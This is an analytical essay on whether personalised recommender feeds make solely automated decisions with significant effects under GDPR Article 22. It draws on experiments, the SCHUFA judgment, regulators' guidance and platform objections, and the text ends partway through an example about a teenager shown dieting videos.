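Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, examined whether people see themselves differently when they think an advert was chosen for them because of their online behaviour. In one experiment, 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw an advert for a fictitious restaurant serving "sophisticated" American food. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), the researchers then told some students that the advert reflected their browsing, told others that it reflected their age, gender and similar facts, and gave a third group no explanation.

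All the students saw the same advert. Those who believed it reflected their browsing were more likely to say it suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food, and that they would buy a voucher for the restaurant. Believing the advert reflected their demographics made no difference to their interest in the voucher. In another experiment, people who received a behaviourally targeted advert for a "green" product saw themselves as greener and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause.

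Summers and colleagues explain this by proposing that people treat such an advert as a label someone else has given them. The label has to be plausible, though. Adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities. The experiments therefore suggest that targeting can strengthen a view people could already hold of themselves, but not that it can give them any view an advertiser likes.

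Later studies have extended this work with different designs. Petro's master's thesis, *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (2020), tested flattering and unflattering adverts on 120 people and found "some support" for the idea that unflattering personalised adverts temporarily change how people see themselves. The results did not support Petro's suspicion that such adverts work by making people feel observed. The thesis also describes a 2018 study by French, in which career recommendations based on women's Facebook data influenced how the women saw themselves.

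*Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) reports that biased recommendations can affect how people see their own confidence and leadership skills. The size of the effect depends partly on whether people attribute the recommendation to their own traits or to something external, such as a software update. But people can be willing to accept a label even when it is wrong. Petro cites interviews by Eslami and colleagues in which many people who saw wrong interests in their advertising profiles looked for reasons why the profile might be right.

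A feed called "For You" presents every item as personally chosen, so it might have the same effect more often than a single advert. There is less evidence for this. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 active TikTok users, who recognised parts of their identity in their feeds and wanted to correct the parts that didn't fit. Interviews can document what people notice and do, but not whether the feed changed how they see themselves.

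A changed self-description may also be more accurate than the old one. The philosophical paper *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommender systems frustrate people's desires about what kind of person to be, because the systems rely on uninformative behaviour. It also argues that they help people understand themselves by prompting them to question their identity. Someone who concludes from their feed that they are a cycling fan may have discovered something true. An experiment can show that the description changed, but not whether the new one is better.

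### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict between these results arises because the studies made different comparisons. Guess and colleagues removed a ranking that people were used to, while Gauthier and colleagues also introduced one to people who had avoided it. Liu and colleagues compared two recommenders with each other. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, which may be why their experiment changed feelings about the other party when switching on X's whole algorithm did not.

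The experiments were also short. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, so a 23-minute session is long for the field. But neither 23 minutes nor seven weeks can show what happens over years of use. Small effects might accumulate, as in some of the simulations, or fade as people get bored or read something else. In Liu and colleagues' first three studies, the next recommendations depended on the side taken by the last video, not on a profile built up over months.

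Almost nobody in these experiments was new to recommendations. People in a control group may have followed accounts years ago because an algorithm suggested them, and watching videos on an imitation of YouTube does not undo the real site's earlier effects. If most of an effect occurs early, an experiment on experienced users will miss it.

Experiments can limit the influence of prior exposure by using material participants cannot have met before. The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms* describes one in which people learned categories in a simplified environment without politics or real-world meaning. Participants given personalised material explored more selectively, formed inaccurate ideas of the categories and were overconfident about the ones they had seen little of. But the experiment measured knowledge, and people can be wrong about a category without liking it any more or less.

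Average effects can also hide large individual differences. An average shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by 0.12, or that one person in ten moved by 1.2 and the rest did not move. An average of zero could mean that nobody moved, or that equal numbers moved equally far in opposite directions. In the X experiment, the effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

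### From the average to one user

In this experiment, about 25.2% of the users who switched to X's algorithmic feed later said that the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If switching didn't lead anyone to reject that view, about 22% of the switchers who held it did so because they switched, and the other 78% would have held it anyway.

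The true share could be higher. If the algorithm turned some people against the view, it must have persuaded more people to adopt it to produce the same difference. In the extreme case, everyone who would have held the view on the chronological feed abandoned it, and everyone who held it on the algorithmic feed did so because of the switch. The results are therefore compatible with any share from 22% to 100%, even before allowing for the large sampling error, so this user cannot determine from them whether the feed changed their mind.

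Testing one person repeatedly would help measure some effects. A service could vary the predicted ratings it shows one user across many films and see how closely that user's own ratings follow. Measuring changes in tastes or opinions by alternating between a ranked and a chronological feed would be harder. If the ranked feed has lasting effects, the chronological periods no longer show what the person would have been like without it.

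A complete log could still show, for example, that the user first saw an activist's posts in the ranked feed, followed the activist a minute later and has seen their posts every day since. That would be good evidence that the ranking led to the follow. It would not show whether the user would have found the activist anyway, through a friend or the news, or whether the posts changed any of the user's opinions.

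The group results are more useful for judging a ranking policy as a whole. A regulator could use a randomised experiment to conclude that a policy shifts users' opinions on average, without identifying whose opinions changed. These experiments were not designed to show whether a feed changed a particular user, so a user who wants to prove that needs other evidence.

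## Whether choosing what to show is a solely automated decision

Even if a feed changes its users, Article 22 applies only if the platform makes a decision about a person and bases it solely on automated processing. Some early readers of the GDPR, including Goodman and Flaxman (2016), expected recommendations to qualify. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, they wrote that the article could prohibit "a wide swath of algorithms" then in use, listing recommendation systems first among their examples. They thought companies might have to overhaul standard techniques. But their paper was about discrimination and explanation, and it did not examine whether a recommendation is a decision.

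The overhaul did not happen. In 2019, Hoofnagle and colleagues thought it plausible that courts and regulators would seldom apply Article 22, just as they had seldom applied its predecessor. Many automated systems only supplement human judgment, and these seemed to fall outside the rule. The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it much harder to exclude credit scoring, which was also on Goodman and Flaxman's list, on that ground. Whether Article 22 covers recommenders is still disputed. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, suggested that some recommenders may make Article 22 decisions. Meta objected that this misapplies the article to ordinary recommender operations.

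### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA sells German businesses predictions of whether consumers will pay what they owe. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* reproduces the full judgment, which concerned a woman called OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

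OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an Article 22 decision.

The Court applied the three conditions in Article 22(1): a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly, based on the article's wording and the mention of a "measure" in Recital 71, so that the word can cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. It found the second condition met because the Wiesbaden court's question described an automated score. On the third, the Wiesbaden court had found that the bank almost always refused the loan when a score was too low.

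The Court therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. It reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information.

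Noguera notes that companies had assumed they could avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. After SCHUFA, an employee's final say over the loan does not stop the score from being an automated decision.

### Comparing a credit score with an interest score

A feed's predictions resemble SCHUFA's. X's network estimates the probability that a user will like or reply to a post, and SCHUFA estimates the probability that a consumer will repay a loan. SCHUFA assumes that people will behave like others with comparable characteristics, and recommenders also learn from the behaviour of similar users. The ranking probably depends on the score even more closely than the bank's answer to a loan application does, because the software sorts posts by score, apart from filters and a few adjustments.

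But SCHUFA calculated the score and another company used it, and the Court worried that this division would leave a gap in protection. A platform normally does both itself, so it has the relevant information and cannot blame a customer for the outcome. A user also doesn't need to show that the decision happened at the scoring stage, because the ranking that follows is automated too. The judgment's broad reading of "decision" is therefore more useful to a user than its treatment of scoring.

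That reading has a limit, because the Court partly defined decisions by their effects. A low credit score is serious because banks refuse loans over it. A predicted 10% chance that someone will like a post has no comparable consequence. A court that finds the effect of a ranking trivial could therefore conclude that there was no decision. According to Davis and Schwemer's *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (2023), Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the Court on the case, called the effect on the person the decisive factor.

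Davis and Schwemer also discuss the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's definition, which starts from the ordinary meaning of "decision". Bygrave says that making a decision about someone normally involves adopting an attitude, opinion or stance towards them, as opposed to preparing or supporting a decision. A personalised ranking arguably fits this definition, because the platform acts on a view that the user will respond better to one post than to another.

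### Decisions made in several stages

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Software selects 20 applications, and a recruiter reads them and hires one person. A human chooses whom to hire, but the software rejects 380 people whose applications nobody reads.

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies five complications in applying Article 22 to processes like this, and all can arise here. Human involvement may be adequate for some people and absent for others. It is unclear whether the decision is the software's selection, the recruiter's choice or both, and whether a possible effect is enough to trigger Article 22, for example if the recruiter would have rejected the same 380 people anyway. The software can rule out outcomes before the human becomes involved, and a court that focuses on the last step may overlook the importance of earlier ones. Binns and Veale doubt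 that courts or regulators will find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic cases.

Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, considers the focus on the final decision perhaps the most significant of these problems, because earlier automated steps determine what the final decision-maker can choose from. This applies to feeds such as X's, where the system retrieves candidate posts before ranking them, so even a perfect ranking cannot include a post that the first step missed.

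Davis and Schwemer propose examining each step separately, so that an automated step with a significant effect would count as a decision even if a person made a later one. One objection is that this makes the word "solely" redundant. They reply that Article 22 would cover only the automated step, not the later human decision. The Court took a similar approach in SCHUFA a few months later, though it required the later decision-maker to rely strongly on the automated result.

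### Five candidates for the decision

In a recommender system, a court could locate the decision in at least five places.

| Candidate | Does it concern an individual? | When does it happen? | Could the user contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item shown | Yes | Whenever the system fills a place in the feed | Yes, but usually too late to matter |
| One ranked page | Yes | Whenever the user opens or refreshes the feed | Yes, if the platform logged it |
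| The stored profile | Yes | At each update, often after every click | Yes, if it contains something a person can understand |
| A series of rankings | Yes | Over months, with no clear date | Only with a long and complete log |
| The choice of what to optimise | No, it applies to everyone | When the company sets or changes it | Not as a decision about that user |

A single item may matter if it is, for example, a job advertisement. But Mike (2026) argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that not showing someone a vacancy is normally a "transactional non-selection". The person misses one opportunity, but their standing on the platform stays the same and no record affects what happens next. In a "positional assessment", by contrast, the system assesses a person and changes their future access to opportunities, for example by penalising them or moving them down a ranking. Mike argues that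 only positional assessments can meet Article 22's threshold, and only if they determine access to something substantial, such as income or credit.

A feedback loop makes this distinction harder to apply. In the earlier example of a user who likes two topics equally, a chance imbalance grew until one topic filled nearly the whole feed. Each omission looked like a non-selection without further consequences, but together they changed how the system treated the user.

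A ranked page is a better candidate for the decision than a single item, because the software compares posts with each other and outputs their order. With a log of the scores, the platform could explain why one post appeared above another. But correcting yesterday's page does little for the user, and one page is unlikely to affect them significantly.

Of the five, the stored profile is the closest to a credit score. In its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, discussed a data broker that sorts people into segments by interest and sells the results for marketing. It said that whether this involves an Article 22 decision depends on the circumstances. It also warned that profiling can restrict people to their "suggested preferences", giving newsfeeds as one example.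 That warning is about the risks of profiling in general, so it does not settle whether Article 22 applies.

A Dutch court faced a similar question about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that submitting a risk report about someone affected them significantly, but it did not decide whether the report met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision.

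After SCHUFA, a court could ask how strongly later outcomes depend on the profile, and in a feed they depend on it heavily. But a system may not store a judgment about the user in readable form. On X, for example, a user may find a history of likes to dispute but no entry such as "interested in cycling".

Treating a whole series of rankings as one decision would capture their accumulated effects. Mike supports this approach with rulings about work platforms. In one, Italy's data protection authority found that Article 22 covered Deliveroo's system for ranking riders, because its pattern of allocating delivery slots affected their earnings even though no single shift was decisive. But Deliveroo ranked the riders themselves, and Mike says this ranking affected their standing in all later allocations. The ruling is therefore also consistent with treating the rank as the decision.

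Mike infers from a first-instance Dutch ruling of 2021 that a court could apply Article 22 to individually harmless allocations if there were evidence of their combined harm. That is a plausible extension of the ruling, but the Dutch court did not hold it. SCHUFA does not establish it either. The Court of Justice remarked there that "decision" can include "a number of acts", but it was explaining that different kinds of act can qualify and did not consider whether many small acts can add up to one decision.

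Users often object most to the choice of what to optimise. X, for instance, decided to weight a predicted reply ten times as heavily as a predicted like. But people made that choice for all users at once, so it is neither solely automated nor about an individual. Article 22 can cover the results of applying the weights to one person, but it does not give that person a right to contest the weights themselves.

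A user's most consistent argument is probably that the decision is the profile together with the ranker's use of it. The profile concerns one person, exists at any given moment, and influences every page until the system updates it. The user could therefore rely on the same thing to argue both that there is a decision and that its effects accumulate. The argument weakens if the profile changes so often that no version lasts long enough to have much effect. The user would then need a court to treat the changing profile as one continuing measure, which the Court of Justice has not yet done.

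### What counts as human involvement

The Article 29 Working Party explains that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who has no real influence on the result. Human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, the company should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

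In two cases collected by Mike, a regulator and a court did not accept claims that people had made or reviewed the decisions. In 2021, Portugal's data protection authority examined exam software that used webcam footage to estimate the likelihood that a student was cheating. The university argued that professors made the final decision about whether to investigate. The authority rejected this because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and might end up routinely confirming them. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber could not substantiate its claim that staff had genuinely reviewed the automated termination of four drivers' accounts.

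Spain's authority reached the opposite result in a case about the bank Caixabank, whose employees used customer profiles but exercised their own judgment on credit and prices. It also found that the dating app Grindr had not breached Article 22, because employees examined automated warnings before deciding whether to remove content or block accounts. Mike suggests that after SCHUFA the Grindr reviewers would need a real opportunity to disagree with the system, which is hard to provide if a platform moderates millions of items a day.

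Mike also describes a stricter test from the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, under which the company must prove that a person intervened in the individual decision in a way that would have changed the outcome. General monitoring would not meet this test. Read literally, the test is too strict, because a reviewer who studied a case carefully and agreed with the software would not count as intervening. It makes more sense to require that the reviewer could have changed the outcome.

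An ordinary feed fails even the milder version of this test. If a million users each open a feed ten times a day, the platform produces ten million ranked pages daily. A reviewer who spent one minute on each could check 480 in an eight-hour day, so the platform would need more than 20,000 reviewers. Moderators do remove some posts for breaking the rules, but in doing so they don't consider where a post should rank in a particular user's feed.

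Davis and Schwemer criticise the Working Party's test for adding a vague requirement without explaining its basis in the text. They would instead ask how much the automated part contributed to the effect on the person. For most feeds, both approaches give the same answer on automation, because nobody at the platform intervenes before the user sees the ranking.

### The argument that engineers set the parameters

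A platform could reply that people are involved from the start. X's engineers, for example, chose the weights, and different weights can reverse the order of two posts.

If designing the system counted as human involvement in its decisions, hardly any decision would be solely automated, because people design all software. Even the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which Recital 71 gives as an example, follows criteria that someone chose or approved. The Working Party's test also requires a person who can change the particular decision after considering the relevant data. An engineer who set a weight months earlier doesn't meet that test, because they knew nothing about what a given user would see.

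Regulators have applied Article 22 to systems that follow rules written by people. In 2019, Finland's data protection ombudsman found that it covered the lender Svea Ekonomi's automatic exclusion of credit applicants by age. In 2021, the Italian authority directly rejected the argument that a decision is not solely automated if people set the system's parameters. That case concerned the delivery company Foodinho, whose employees had configured its system by hand. A Dutch court has also rejected the argument, in a dispute about reduced reach on a platform.

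The argument is weaker still for recommenders that learn from data. Engineers at X choose how much a predicted reply counts in the ranking, but the network learns to predict how likely each user is to reply. That makes it harder to attribute an individual ranking to human judgment.

### The argument that the user makes the final choice

A platform could also argue that its software only makes suggestions and the user decides what to watch. The Working Party's guidelines seem to offer some support for this. In one of their examples, software produces what is in effect a recommendation about a person, and the decision is not solely automated because a human reviews the recommendation and considers other factors before deciding. A user who looks at 20 suggested videos and opens one has arguably done the same.

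But the human in that example decides about someone else. A user's click is not review by the controller. Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention "on the part of the controller", and it would make little sense if the protected person's own involvement could remove the protection. If it could, a lender could let software set a borrower's interest rate and call the result a human decision because the borrower accepted it.

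Choosing which item to open is also a different decision from choosing which items to show. If a job site has 10,000 vacancies and its software shows a user 20 of them, the user chooses among the 20, but the software alone excludes the other 9,980. Some feeds start the next video automatically, so the user can stop it only after the system has shown it.

The safer answer to the platform's argument is that its decision is the selection itself, which is complete once the page appears, whatever the user then clicks. SCHUFA is an imperfect comparison. The Court found an automated decision there even though a bank employee made a later one, but the user cannot take the bank's place in that reasoning because the GDPR's definition of a third party excludes the data subject. The bank also followed low scores almost every time, while users ignore much of what a feed offers them.

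The user's earlier clicks help produce the ranking, as a platform might point out, but this does not make the user a reviewer of it. Similarly, a borrower does not become a reviewer of a credit score because their payment history helped produce it.

The argument from user choice is stronger when the user sets the rule. Someone who sorts flights by price has chosen the criterion, and the software applies it without predicting anything about them. A user who ticks "cycling" in a list of interests has much less control, because the platform decides how much the tick counts relative to everything else it has recorded about them. In an ordinary feed, being able to scroll past a post may make the ranking's effect less serious, but it does not involve a human in producing the ranking.

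## Whether shaping preferences is a similarly significant effect

Article 22 covers a personalised ranking that counts as a solely automated decision only if it affects the user seriously enough. The user has to rely on the phrase "similarly significantly affects", which the GDPR does not define. The fullest official explanation of the phrase is in the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, which the EDPB still uses.

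### The Working Party's three criteria

The Working Party wrote that the effects must be "sufficiently great or important to be worthy of attention". It then listed three criteria, joined by "or". A decision meets the threshold if it has the potential to:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on them
- in the most extreme case, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

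On its face, the first criterion covers a shift in preferences because it mentions choices. The second also covers it if the new preference lasts. Neither criterion requires the person to lose money or be refused anything.

The first criterion also lists behaviour separately from choices, so a user may not have to prove a preference shift. If a personalised feed leads someone to watch videos for three hours a day instead of one, their behaviour has changed a great deal even if they like the same things as before. A change in behaviour is easier to measure than a change in taste, and in the experiments behaviour changed more readily than attitudes.

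The word "potential" also helps the user. Randomised experiments rarely show that a ranking changed a particular person, but a court that asks only about potential effects can use their average results. The court cannot accept every remote possibility, though, because even a film recommendation could in principle inspire someone to become a surgeon. A sensible reading would cover effects that the platform could foresee from its system's design and its users.

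The Working Party's explanation of "significantly" uses the word itself, so it doesn't settle how large an effect must be. Every successful recommendation changes a choice. A shop does this when it suggests batteries to someone buying a torch and the customer adds them to the basket, but nobody thinks Article 22 prohibits the suggestion. The Working Party also said that the effect must be comparable to that of a decision with legal effects, and its examples were decisions about credit, health services, jobs and education.

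These examples suggest that what a choice concerns matters as well as how much it changes. A large shift in someone's taste in background music may be less serious than a small shift in their willingness to see a doctor. A court would therefore have to consider at least the size of the shift, how long it lasts and what it concerns. The Working Party did not explain how to weigh these factors.

### Adverts and vulnerable people

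The Working Party came closest to addressing feeds when it discussed targeted advertising. It thought that in many typical cases an advert would not have a similarly significant effect, such as when a mainstream fashion retailer advertises to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who are probably interested in clothes.

It named four things that could change the answer: how intrusive the profiling is, including tracking across websites and devices; what the person expects and wants; how the advert reaches them; and whether the advertiser uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities. Processing that hardly affects most people may seriously affect some groups. For example, someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans may take out the loans and end up deeper in debt.

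Two of these factors usually favour the platform. People who open a feed called "For You" expect it to be personalised, and a recommender that uses only their activity on the same service is less intrusive than one that follows them around the web. The way a feed delivers content can count against the platform, for example if the next video starts automatically, and vulnerability depends on the user.

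The same ranking system could therefore make Article 22 decisions about some of its users but not others. To comply, a platform may have to profile people more closely to find out who is vulnerable. It could avoid that by applying the protections to everyone, or at least to any user shown certain kinds of content.

### The EDPB's position on recommenders

The EDPB extended this reasoning to recommender systems in its September 2025 draft guidelines on how the GDPR interacts with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. In paragraph 84, it said it could not rule out that showing someone specific content through a recommender is an Article 22 decision, "notably when they can have serious consequences for individuals". It quoted the Working Party's three criteria in a footnote.

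In paragraph 85, the EDPB explained that the effect could be economic and social instead of legal. It asked for particular attention to systems that could propose content, services or products with a prolonged or permanent impact, or with a significant effect on behaviour or choices. Its examples were recommenders for housing and job offers.

Both examples involve access to something people need, so they are similar to credit and education. The description before them is much wider, because it mentions content as well as services and products. A news or video feed can certainly affect behaviour, but the EDPB did not apply the criteria to one, so the two paragraphs do not establish how much influence would be enough.

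The EDPB adopted a final version to replace the draft on 17 September 2026 and announced it four days later. The executive summary of *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) repeats, almost word for word, the draft's central point that it "cannot be excluded" that a recommendation is an Article 22 decision, notably where the consequences can be serious.

The EDPB kept this position despite considerable opposition. The EDPB (2026) reports that its consultation drew 33 contributions, 18 of them from companies and business associations, and that concerns were raised about applying Article 22 to recommenders and advertising. In response, it clarified that not all recommender systems pose risks and added a footnote to the advertising section about criticism of a broad reading of Article 22. EDPB guidelines do not bind courts, but they come from the authorities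 that enforce the GDPR, so ignoring them is risky for a platform.

### What the platforms objected to

Meta argued that the EDPB trivialised the threshold in the draft by treating anything that might upset or disappoint a person as significant. In its view, Article 22 is for decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life, such as those about pensions, credit or essential medicines. Meta also complained that without clear criteria for a "significant effect", ordinary profiling could fall under the article.

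The complaint about criteria is fair, but the complaint about disappointment is less fair, at least for recommenders, because the EDPB limited its remark to serious consequences. Meta supported its narrow reading with the Working Party's list of examples, but the Working Party presented them as decisions that could qualify and didn't suggest the list was complete. The list also includes decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity, which supports what the EDPB said about job recommendations.

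DOT Europe (2025), an association of internet companies, argued that content a user "can freely ignore" clearly falls below the threshold. It said the Working Party had limited Article 22 to substantial, lasting effects on a person's circumstances or opportunities.

DOT Europe's test is narrower than the Working Party's. It omits "behaviour" and "choices", the words that describe a preference shift, which the Working Party listed alongside "circumstances". The Working Party also treated a prolonged impact as an alternative to a significant one rather than an additional requirement.

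Being able to ignore content matters, since someone who scrolls past a video is affected less than someone refused a loan. But users can't choose to see a job vacancy that the system left out. Content may also influence people precisely because they didn't think it worth resisting, and the borrower in the Working Party's example could have ignored the loan adverts.

DOT Europe made a stronger point when it noted that the EDPB had quoted the three criteria without applying them to recommenders, and had omitted the Working Party's example of an advert that falls below the threshold. It also objected to the EDPB's use of the SCHUFA case, arguing that scoring a bank customer is fundamentally different from recommending content. The EDPB had cited the case to show that "decision" has a broad meaning and that effects can be economic and social, but neither point establishes that recommending a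 video is comparable to deciding on a loan.

Ecommerce Europe, which represents online sellers, was more sympathetic. It shared the concern about significant effects and asked for more nuanced criteria that consider a system's context, purpose and actual impact on users. DOT Europe similarly wanted guidance on advertising to depend on "demonstrable impact". Both requests would move the test away from a system's "potential" to affect users, which is the Working Party's standard, and towards its actual effects. That would make it easier for platforms to predict which of their systems are covered, but harder for users to prove that a system is covered, since the platform holds the logs and runs the experiments.

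*Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025), from the civil society group EDRi, criticises the EDPB for describing recommenders mainly as useful. It does not address the Article 22 threshold or answer the objections above point by point. According to EDRi, platforms also use recommenders to maximise screen time, amplify polarising content and push people into buying more. EDRi asked the EDPB to examine whether platforms can personalise on such a scale without consent and still respect the GDPR principles of fairness and data minimisation.

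If EDRi is right about those purposes, it would help a user under Article 22, because an effect the platform is trying to achieve is plainly foreseeable. But EDRi's proposed route avoids the "similarly significant" threshold, because it relies on the principles of fairness and data minimisation, which apply to all processing of personal data, however small the effect.

### What credit cases suggest about the threshold

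Courts have mostly considered significant effects in disputes about credit. Under Recital 71 and the SCHUFA judgment, a refused loan clearly counts as a significant effect, but neither gives much guidance on smaller refusals.

Disputes under Article 22 can involve small sums. The Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, arose because a mobile phone operator refused someone a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The judges had to decide what explanation the customer was owed, not whether the refusal was serious enough for Article 22 to apply, so the judgment doesn't set a minimum.

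A Bavarian appeal court addressed the threshold more directly in a 2025 credit case. It considered the matter's importance to daily life and the alternatives on the market, and it placed the burden of proof on the claimant. A reference from Austria's Supreme Court about online retailers may let the Court of Justice say more about everyday purchases.

The Bavarian factors would weigh against finding a similarly significant effect for most feeds. Few people need a particular entertainment app the way they need a bank account, and a user who dislikes one app can open another. The case would be stronger for job and housing platforms, especially where one site carries most of the local listings.

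However, the question about alternatives doesn't suit a preference shift very well. If a bank refuses someone a loan, they know about it, still want the loan and can apply elsewhere. But someone whose tastes have changed may not know it and may no longer want the alternatives, and switching to another app doesn't restore their old tastes. A court that asked only whether other services were available would overlook how a preference shift differs from a refusal.

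The burden of proof may be the greater obstacle. Someone refused credit can produce the refusal letter, but someone challenging a feed would need to show what the system displayed, what they would have chosen without it, and why the difference matters. How much of this they must prove depends on whether the court requires an actual effect or accepts the "potential" for one, as the Working Party does. If potential is enough, the claimant could use experiments on other users as evidence, provided those users and the system tested were similar enough.

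### Can many trivial selections add up to one significant effect?

A single ranked page hardly ever changes anyone's tastes. The user therefore has to argue that the effects of thousands of pages add up.

Whether they do is partly a factual matter. Suppose each page raises a user's chance of choosing topic A over topic B by 0.01 percentage points, and the user opens ten pages a day. If nothing fades, the shift after a year is 36.5 points. But if each small effect loses half its strength every week, the total levels off at

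$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 2^{-1/7}} \approx 1.1$$

percentage points, where 0.1 is the daily effect and $2^{-1/7}$ is the fraction that survives from one day to the next. The user sees 3,650 pages in both cases. Counting selections is therefore not enough, and the claimant also needs evidence that the effects last. That evidence is better for some effects than for others. A followed account stays on the user's list until they remove it, whereas an opinion may drift back.

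The legal obstacle is that Article 22(1) covers "a decision" that has a significant effect, so the effect must come from that decision. If every page is a separate decision, the user has 3,650 decisions with trivial effects, and nothing in the text allows a court to add those effects together. The user also cannot single out the page that made the total significant, because that page contributed no more than the others.

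The argument works only if a single decision produces the whole effect, such as the user's profile together with the ranker's continuing use of it. The Court of Justice has not yet accepted that as a single decision, but the Working Party's example of loan adverts gives some support for doing so. A person who is "regularly" targeted has seen many adverts, and the Working Party considered how the campaign might affect them.

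The EDPB's draft guidance on adverts can support either side. In paragraph 62, the EDPB said that an assessment should consider the characteristics of the processing, "including at the level of each individual advertisement delivery". "Including" suggests that the individual advert is one level among several. But a platform could reply that the effect has to be significant at that level too.

A platform could also object that a decision cannot come into existence gradually. The GDPR requires the platform to tell people about Article 22 decisions and their likely consequences when it collects their data, and to qualify for an exception before it makes such a decision. It cannot do either for a decision that turns out to be significant only after a year of scrolling.

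This is a good objection to adding up effects afterwards, but it is much weaker if the court asks in advance whether personalising the feed for this user, for as long as they keep using it, has the potential to affect them significantly. A platform can answer that at the start, just as a lender can assess a repayment plan without waiting for the last instalment.

There would still have to be some limit, or any service that people use for years would be covered, even a weather app that makes thousands of small selections without threatening anybody's autonomy. The feedback loop is one possible limit. In a feed that learns, each ranking affects the behaviour that the next ranking relies on, so the selections form a connected process controlled by one company. Unrelated adverts from different shops lack that connection. The loop's result must also be serious, but the loop gives a court a reason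 to treat some series of selections, but not others, as one measure.

### A music app

A listener who used to play rock and jazz equally now prefers jazz, after getting mostly jazz from an app for two years. The app has changed the listener's choices, perhaps permanently. This meets the first two criteria if they are read literally.

A court would probably still find the effect too slight, even though musical taste can matter a great deal to people. Liking jazz more doesn't reduce anyone's income, health or access to services, and the listener can still play rock. The Bavarian factors also support this conclusion, because the app isn't essential and has plenty of competitors. The requirement that an effect be comparable to a legal one must exclude some effects, and a change like this is a good candidate.

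The ranking may matter far more to a jazz musician whose income depends on it than to a listener. The listener cannot rely on that effect, because Article 22 requires an effect on the person the decision concerns. The musician would need a separate claim about how the system treats them, much like a user's complaint that a platform has reduced the reach of their posts.

### A job board

A nurse uses a job board that lists 100 suitable posts at €38,000 a year and 100 at €34,000. The nurse happens to click first on some nearby, lower-paid posts. The board learns from these clicks and soon fills 18 of the 20 places on the nurse's page with similar posts.

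If the nurse takes a lower-paid post as a result, they earn €4,000 a year less. This affects the nurse's circumstances whether or not their preferences change. Their preferences may change too. After months of seeing few better-paid posts, the nurse might conclude that they are out of reach and stop applying for them, even when a colleague sends one. A neutral list of vacancies would then no longer be enough to undo the effect.

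The job board is the strongest case for coverage under the existing guidance. The EDPB names job offers, the Working Party names employment opportunities, and work clearly matters to daily life. If the board steered women or older applicants towards worse-paid posts, the third criterion would also apply, even without proof that preferences had shifted.

The claim could still fail on the facts. A nurse who can easily search all 200 posts and sort them by salary has lost less than one who can see only what the board recommends. If other sites carry the same vacancies, the board will say that its page was only a convenience. And a single omitted post will seldom be enough, since the nurse might not have applied or got the job. The claim is stronger if it concerns how the board treats the nurse over time.

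### A political feed

A user's feed might show more posts from one side of politics, and over several weeks the user's opinions on current issues might move in that direction. This shift has a stronger claim to being "similarly significant" than a change in musical taste, because political choices are more important and the law already treats data about political opinions as sensitive. But the effect may be too small to qualify. In the experiment on X's own algorithm, switching it on moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations on average, with no significant change in party identification.

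Small average effects can matter a lot in an election. If a feed changed the vote of one user in a hundred, a platform with 10 million voting users would shift 100,000 votes. But Article 22 applies to effects on the individual ("him or her"), not on the country, and 99 in a hundred users in this example would have voted the same way without the feed.

The Working Party gave no minimum probability for a "potential" to significantly affect someone's choices, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of voting differently qualifies. A court that focused on the importance of voting could decide that it does. It could equally decide that it doesn't, because newspapers, friends and campaign posters carry a similar chance and being open to persuasion is a normal part of politics. Personalisation makes the feed different from a poster, but it doesn't by itself make the effect larger.

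The claim would be more convincing with evidence that the ranking had a lasting effect on what the user sees, such as leading them to follow activist accounts that still fill their feed, or that the platform had deliberately favoured one side. Without either, an ordinary political feed probably does not have a similarly significant effect on most users, on the present evidence.

### A teenager shown dieting videos

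A 14-year-old watches a few dieting videos to the end, and the app recommends more. Within weeks, dieting videos make up most of the feed, and the teenager begins to skip meals.

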